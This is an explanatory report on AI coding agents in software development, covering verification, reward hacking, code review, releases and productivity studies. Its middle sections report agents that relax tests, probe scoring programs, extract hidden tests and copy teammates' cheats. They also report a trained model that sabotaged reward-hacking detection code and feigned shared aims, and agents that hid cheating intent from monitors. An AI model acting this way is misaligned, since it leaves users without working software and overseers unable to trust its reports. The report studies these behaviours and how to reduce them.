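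Proof checking can have weak points too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Researchers used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel was sound. The false proof worked only because it relied on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within days. Independent checkers, like the two that accepted the agents' much longer Fermat proof, make this kind of error far less likely.

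Writing the specification is probably the largest remaining task. VeriContest supplies an expert-reviewed specification for each problem, and Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch. Even their specification for reversing the digits of a number is longer than the function. A full specification of the CSV export would have to describe the database, the permission rules and how spreadsheet programs read text.

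A team can instead prove one important property and test the rest. For the export, it might prove that the file never contains an invoice the user isn't allowed to view. Violating this property could expose private data, and stating it takes one line once the permission rule is formally defined. An empty file would also satisfy the property, so the team would still need ordinary tests to check that the right invoices appear.

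## Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Gaps in tests and specifications also leave room for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing the task as intended.

Suppose the invoice application lets customers pay in installments, and the function that divides the bill loses a cent. It splits 1,000 cents into three payments of 333, and a test fails because they add up to 999. An agent told to fix the function could add the missing cent to one of the payments. It could also edit the test:

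```python
assert sum(split(1000, 3)) == 1000             # original
assert abs(sum(split(1000, 3)) - 1000) <= 1    # relaxed
```

The relaxed test passes, the agent reports success, and customers still underpay by a cent.

An honest error, such as misreading the wine shop's age rule, is different, and so is a badly written test. If the test required payments of 334, 333 and 333, an agent that added the cent to the last payment would fail even though it had fixed the bug. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that a leading model didn't solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had material flaws.

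Whether something counts as cheating depends on the instructions. If the company had decided that a cent doesn't matter, relaxing the test would be a reasonable fix. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, with or without intent to deceive.

### How training can teach it

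When reinforcement learning uses tests to score a model's attempts, the score doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth passes by relaxing the test. The average score is 0.125, so the training program reinforces the cheat with a strength of 0.875 and discourages each honest attempt with a strength of 0.125. If one of the honest attempts had also passed, the program would have reinforced it exactly as much as the cheat.

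Cheating raises an agent's score most on tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly, and on tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution can pass. A company can undo any assertions the agent relaxed by restoring the original tests before scoring, but an agent with access to files and the internet may find other weaknesses. Desai and colleagues cite research that found an agent could cheat the scoring programs for over 15% of the tasks in five major benchmarks.

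### How often agents cheat

Desai and colleagues also used a model to search all 1,300 runs of their own benchmark, SWE-Marathon, for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward a shortcut, such as probing the scoring program. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 of these submissions. But the search could find only cheating that left a trace, so the true rates may be higher.

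The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness may matter too. Of the GPT-5.5 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, cheating accounted for 24% in Codex and 57% in an open-source harness called Terminus 2.

Frequent cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

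METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which it should succeed half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
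| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The standard method may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

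### Tasks with no honest solution

Deciding whether an agent cheated on an ordinary task takes judgment. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this difficulty by making tasks that no honest agent could pass. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and a set of short programming problems called LiveCodeBench, to contradict the task description. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had violated these instructions.

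GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with conflicting tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong test value, perhaps because the contradiction is easier to see in a small program. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that treated the tested input as a special case.

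These percentages suggest how agents may behave when they encounter faulty tests, which real projects contain. Most tasks in everyday work have an honest solution, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat there.

Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence is patchy. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's results on a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of them, and the later Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5%. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates were 37.5% and 20%.

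In recent cybersecurity tests by AISI, five models had to break into a simulated system without going outside set limits, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

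The largest reported improvement appears in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). On difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48.2% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller gain in a broader comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often with Astra as with Sol. Those flags cover more than reward hacking, but the tasks are much closer to ordinary software work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a test without failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

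### Cheating spreads between agents

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions. Of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and labeled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

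The teams' instructions also contributed, because they said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the first round, before the record contained anything, 33% of team agents cheated. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A teammate's example also had a large effect. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

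Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission clearly matters. But the record still showed agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, and most of them copied the cheat. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always labeled rejected, went on to cheat. A team that keeps a shared log should probably remove rejected cheats from it, since labeling them may not be enough to deter other agents.

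In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The overall cheating rate had risen from 11% to 30% three rounds after the first agents saw its work and responded. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Cheating didn't always carry over to later problems. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting a new session seems to remove most of the earlier cheat's influence.

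Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or other setups. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of their order in SWE-Marathon. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they can't show how often cheating starts to spread in real projects.

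### From cheating to wider misbehavior

Vaid's agents all had fixed weights. If a model learns to cheat during training, the effects can last longer and reach beyond coding. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training program that were vulnerable to those methods.

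The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chat but left much of its misbehavior in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on almost every task. A likely explanation is that training a model to break rules leads it to misbehave more generally,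 and permission removes the link between cheating and other misbehavior.

The researchers supplied the methods and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the experiment doesn't show that models in public use have the same problem. But it gives companies a reason to care about cheating in training even when the resulting code is harmless.

### What reduces cheating

*ImpossibleBench* offers the most direct comparison of remedies. These figures are for tasks with conflicting tests:

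| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and call a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

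Clearer instructions are easy to write, but they helped much less in large repositories than on short problems. Giving the agent a way to stop worked far better for OpenAI's models, though it did little for Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, the harness kept returning failed work for another attempt, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated attempts increase cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

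Warnings from other agents can also reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Better tests are the most reliable way to stop cheats from succeeding. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero, partly because an agent can't match a wrong answer it hasn't seen. Hiding them also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without lowering those scores, but agents could still write code that recognized the tested inputs.

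SWE-Marathon used hidden checks and limited network access, and before release its designers had an agent look for shortcuts in each task. None of the bypasses they detected earned credit, but agents kept submitting them, and an agent that cheats leaves the user without working software even if the cheat is blocked. New weaknesses also turn up after known ones are fixed. METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on when it revised its task set in January, but five months later GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to cheat on others.

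Changing the rewards addresses the cause of cheating, but a penalty can teach agents to hide it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalized agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against that reasoning. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior partly to changes in how it grades attempts during reinforcement learning, but it also changed the earlier training data, so the effect of the grading is unclear.

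Reading transcripts can catch cheating that passes every test. In *ImpossibleBench*, models acting as monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Asking the agent about its own cheating is less dependable. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

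Human checking is slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A full evaluation, including this review, takes at least one to two weeks. A software team can check the installment bug more easily because the relaxed assertion appears in the pull request, but the reviewer has to read test changes as carefully as code changes.

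## Review, release and operation

After a change passes its tests, it still has to get from the pull request to the customers. The CSV export would go through five stages, and agents can now do some of the work in each:

| Stage | What agents can do | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Read the error from a failed build and submit a fix | Which checks can block a merge |
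| Review | Summarize the change, point out likely bugs, check that the author dealt with earlier comments | Whether the feature is right and fits the design |
| Merge | Resolve conflicts with newer code | Whether to approve the change |
| Gradual release | Prepare the release and compare error rates | How many customers get the export first |
| Operation | Sort alerts, search logs, suggest a cause | Whether to roll back, and what to tell customers |

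*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024) reports that a change at Google merges once the author and all reviewers are satisfied and no automatic check blocks it. A team can rent more computers to run more automatic checks, but it can't add experienced reviewers as easily.

### Why review becomes scarce

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 40 changes a week and developers submit 30. If agents raise submissions to 90, the queue grows by 50 a week. After four weeks, 200 changes are waiting, which is five weeks of reviewing. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend less than half as long on each change.

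Code review takes up authors' time as well as reviewers'. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that authors at Google spent about 60 minutes of active work on the average change between sending it for review and submitting the final version. At that rate, a team that went from 30 changes a week to 90 would go from 30 hours of this work to 90. The figure predates coding agents, which can now answer many comments. But the work grew almost in proportion to the number of comments, so an AI reviewer that raises many minor points could add to authors' work.

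*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company and interviews with 24 others, most of whom had heavy review loads. All four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of the survey respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

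Respondents also reported more oversized pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of public repositories disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's, even when the studies use the same dataset.

Some changes may get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Maintainers (the people who look after a project) may have read some of these without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the recorded comments.

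### How much agent code people accept

A project may reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

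Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automatic tests did. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different code or didn't solve the reported problem.

Unlike human developers, who can normally respond to comments, the agents had only one attempt, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR made the evaluation easier in one respect by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests.

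In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of coding agents, collecting almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their conversations. About 59% of the agents' code survived into commits. Developers left out most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, while Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%.

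The first release of the dataset, with about 6,000 sessions, gave a survival rate of 44%. Better models may explain part of the increase to 59%, but the later release also covers more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents. The 59% may be too high for agent use in general, because the dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned all the code. Discarded code can also still help a developer decide what to build.

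### Code that people can maintain and understand

An agent may write a new function to format dates for the CSV export without noticing that the application already has one. Both functions work, but when the company changes its date format, someone has to find and update both. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 39% of respondents said they saw this kind of duplication more often than before AI-assisted coding and 26% said less often, a difference just short of statistical significance.

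Suggestions from AI reviewers can also make code harder to maintain. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Code grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted suggestions from AI agents than when they adopted suggestions from people. This growth isn't always a fault, because handling a forgotten case usually takes extra code.

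In the Newman survey, 49% of respondents said authors submit code they can't explain more often than before, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described authors answering questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers then have to work out the reason for a change as well as whether it is correct. Most respondents (62%) also found review less useful for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with how the codebase works.

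InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that also found the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits from that conclusion.

### What AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and developers had found the other half afterward. The researchers gave each agent the original pull request without mentioning a bug, then checked whether any of its top five comments identified the bug.

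The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs for about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% is the stronger argument for adding an AI reviewer, because all of those bugs had reached the main code.

Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from a company's private repositories. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so agents more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked. They also did worse on large changes. Humans were better at spotting maintainability problems, and agents at spotting severe bugs.

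Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects, but two of the three review agents tested couldn't run code or use tools. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that AI reviewers raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That test gives no credit for good AI comments that no human reviewer had thought of.

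AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which the study by Yang and colleagues didn't measure. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and only one had to identify the known bug for it to count as found. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reported errors in correct code, and that more detailed prompts could make this worse. Reviewers that raise fewer false alarms can miss more bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool caught only 8% of known defects.

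Developers often ignore review comments from AI agents. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. At least 85% of the conversations started by an agent ended after its first comment, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong.

AI review doesn't seem to have solved the capacity problem. In the Newman survey, 78% of respondents who answered questions about AI review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made reviews faster. Yet respondents who used AI review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

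### Shared blind spots

If two checks each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of bugs get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same bugs, 30% still get through.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family tend to miss the same bugs because they share training data and methods. An outside specification gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. A reviewer that sees only the wine shop's `age > 18` has no basis for flagging it, whichever model it runs on. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

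Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested different pairings on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and returned a final program. The table shows how many of the final programs were correct:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
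| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews of its own drafts fixed three programs and broke three. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13, so having a different model review the code can do harm if that model is weaker at the task. Self-review can help, since GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 13 points. These reviewers replaced the code directly. If they had only commented, the model that wrote the code could have rejected the bad changes.

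In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But this combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer. The study is small, and Song excluded one batch of results because their origin was uncertain.

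A second model seems worth adding as a reviewer if it is at least as strong as the model that wrote the code. Giving the reviewer the original requirements and letting it run the code should also help, because both provide evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgment.

### Gradual release and incidents

Some faults appear only with real customers and real data. Many teams therefore start with a canary release, in which only a small share of customers gets the new version. The team compares the new version's error rate and speed with the old version's. If the results look good, more customers get the new version. Otherwise the team rolls back to the previous version.

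Suppose customers run 10,000 exports a day and the new version fails 1% of the time. If a canary release gives the new version to 1% of customers, it handles about 100 exports a day, and the chance of at least one failure that day is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With 5% of customers, the chance is over 99%. But if the export fails only on the very large files that customers request at the end of the month, a mid-month canary release will miss the problem however many customers it includes.

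Error rates also won't reveal a fault that the system records as a success. If the export ignores the permission rules and gives customers other people's invoices, every download still completes normally. Rolling back would stop further leaks but couldn't recover the files customers had already downloaded.

When an alert arrives, an agent can search the logs, list recent releases and suggest which one caused the problem. For example, it might find that servers began running out of memory soon after the export launched, and that the export builds each file in memory. InfoQ describes a talk by two Netflix engineers, Prasanna Vijayanathan and Renzo Sanchez-Silva, on using Claude and graph databases to sort incidents and find their causes. Their monitoring system handles 38 million events per second.

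Such a diagnosis may be wrong, because other things could have changed at the same time. When rolling back is safe, it is also a useful test. If the errors stop, the release probably caused them. Rolling back is riskier if the new version has changed how the database stores invoices, because the old version may not be able to read them. A person usually decides whether to roll back, partly because an agent that can change production systems can also damage them.

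Faster development may bring more of these incidents. Bhati cites Google's 2025 DORA study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, in which greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery. The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the instability.

### Matching the checks to the risk

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people review all agent-written code won't work, because the review queue cancels the gains from faster coding. It proposes that independent agents review the code and that people step in only when an agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold. Because it found low detection rates, *CR-Bench-v2* recommends instead that agents assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

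The right answer probably depends on the change. Bhati recommends fitting the checks to the risk, so that a documentation edit gets far fewer than a high-risk change. For the invoice application, a team might set these rules:

| | Fix a typo in the user guide | Change how the application splits a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Spelling and broken links | All tests, a security scan, and a check that installments always add up to the bill |
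| AI review | One quick pass | Two strong models, each with the written requirements |
| Human review | Occasional samples | Someone responsible for payments, who also reads the changes to tests |
| Release | Everyone at once | 1% of customers first, through a full billing cycle |
| If it goes wrong | Correct the page | Stop the release, repair the charges and tell the customers |

If 50 of the team's 90 weekly changes are safe enough to skip human review, the other 40 are exactly as many as its reviewers can handle, though they would still need to judge those quickly. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures other than AI review helped most, the two most popular answers were having authors review their own changes before submitting them and giving reviewers more context about what a change is for.

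It is hard to decide which changes can safely skip review. Interviewees in the same study used to read less closely when they trusted the author, but this no longer works if they can't tell how much of the code the author has read. File types can be misleading too. AGENTS.md looks like documentation, but an edit to it can change how every later agent works on the project. A rule based on what a mistake could damage is safer, and the agent that wrote the change shouldn't apply the rule. The team can also have people review a random five of the 50 skipped changes each week, and tighten the rule if they find serious problems.

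## Effects on delivery speed and cost

Agents can produce changes faster than people can review and release them, so the measured benefit depends heavily on which stage of the lifecycle researchers look at. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that AI tools together raised developers' commits by 180% but their releases by only 30%. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found no clear gain in merged pull requests from using a stronger model. The main studies also differ in their methods and in the tools they cover:

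| Study | Comparison | Tools | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three field experiments | 4,867 developers, with or without AI at random | GitHub Copilot autocomplete, from 2022 | 26% more completed tasks |
| METR, first trial | 246 tasks by 16 developers, with or without AI at random | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, second trial | Over 800 tasks by 57 developers, same method | From August 2025 | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, but the data are unreliable |
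| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 developers, before and after adopting a tool | Autocomplete in 2022, agents in 2025 | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
| Hua | 297 developers who lost a model for 19 days | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | No clear change in the share of pull requests merged |
| METR, pilot | One task, with one of two models at random | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, published November 2026 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

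### Trials with and without AI

Bhati reports a 26.08% increase in completed tasks across the three field experiments combined. Random assignment prevents the most enthusiastic developers from all ending up in the AI group. But Hua notes that developers in such experiments often don't use the tool they are assigned, which makes its effect harder to estimate. The tool offered only autocomplete, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of agents.

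In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers listed work they planned to do on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That interval may be too narrow for other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* calculates that if AI's effect varies between trials as much as treatment effects do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

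In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust either estimate, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial.

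One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If enough developers do that, the trial loses the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Task times were hard to measure too, because some people worked on something else while an agent ran.

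METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* puts the overall speedup in the data at about 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor high speedups. Even the higher estimate can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR notes that speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that a developer would never have spent five hours on, the agent saves time on that task, but the chart may be worth very little. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged AI's effect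 before, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### What a stronger model adds

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes its latest pilot, which gave everyone AI and the same task so that nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back a suitable task. METR gave each participant one of two models at random, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and asked them to speed up a model-training script. Each person could spend up to eight hours actively working on it. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart.

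That is a large difference, but it comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal and a lot of room for improvement. Hua used a natural experiment to study everyday work. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Hua compared changes in their pull requests with changes in those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

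Access to Fable 5 had no clear effect on the share of pull requests merged within a week, which was 1.4 percentage points higher with access (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five other model upgrades in 2026 also had no clear effect, changing the share by −0.9 points on average. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a modest gain is still possible.

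The merge rate was a poor measure for detecting a difference because it was already above 90%. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author considered the work finished, not how long it took. Also, not all Fable 5 users returned to the model after the suspension. It appeared in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and 27% afterward.

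Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model can already do, so a better model adds few successes. This would also explain why the result differs from that of METR's pilot, where the task was open-ended and a stronger model could keep finding improvements.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues cover much more of the process from writing code to delivering it to customers. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use, and divided AI coding tools into autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

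Adopters are hard to compare with other developers because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and some apparent non-adopters use AI privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier and had opened a pull request on the equivalent date, then compared how much each developer's activity changed. If an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 9 (up 125%) and the match went from 4 to 5 (up 25%), the estimated effect for that pair would be 100%.

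The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | about +30% |

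Autonomous agents account for only 34 points of the 180%. The combined column adds estimates from different groups of developers, some who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. The 30% for releases includes no effect from autonomous agents, because they can't issue releases themselves.

These are also averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who rarely commit. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises only 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, or about 90% combined, which is still large but half the headline figure.

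To check whether busy periods explained the results, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise in commits, some of which Docker may have caused. Busy periods therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the 109% rise for supervised agents. The method has other weaknesses, though:

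- Because the matched developers come from a year earlier, anything else that improved during that year, such as chatbots, can look like an effect of the tool.
- The study covers only public repositories. It identified 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent, although these people did 73% of their work with it in public.
- The release estimates cover only developers who had issued a release in the weeks before adoption, such as 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. The gain was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for Copilot's supervised agent and Codex.

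The claim that coding has sped up more than releasing is therefore better supported than the exact size of either effect.

Commits by early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Hua found no similar jump in merged work after the 2026 upgrades. Both results can be right, because Hua looked only one week ahead and used a different measure.

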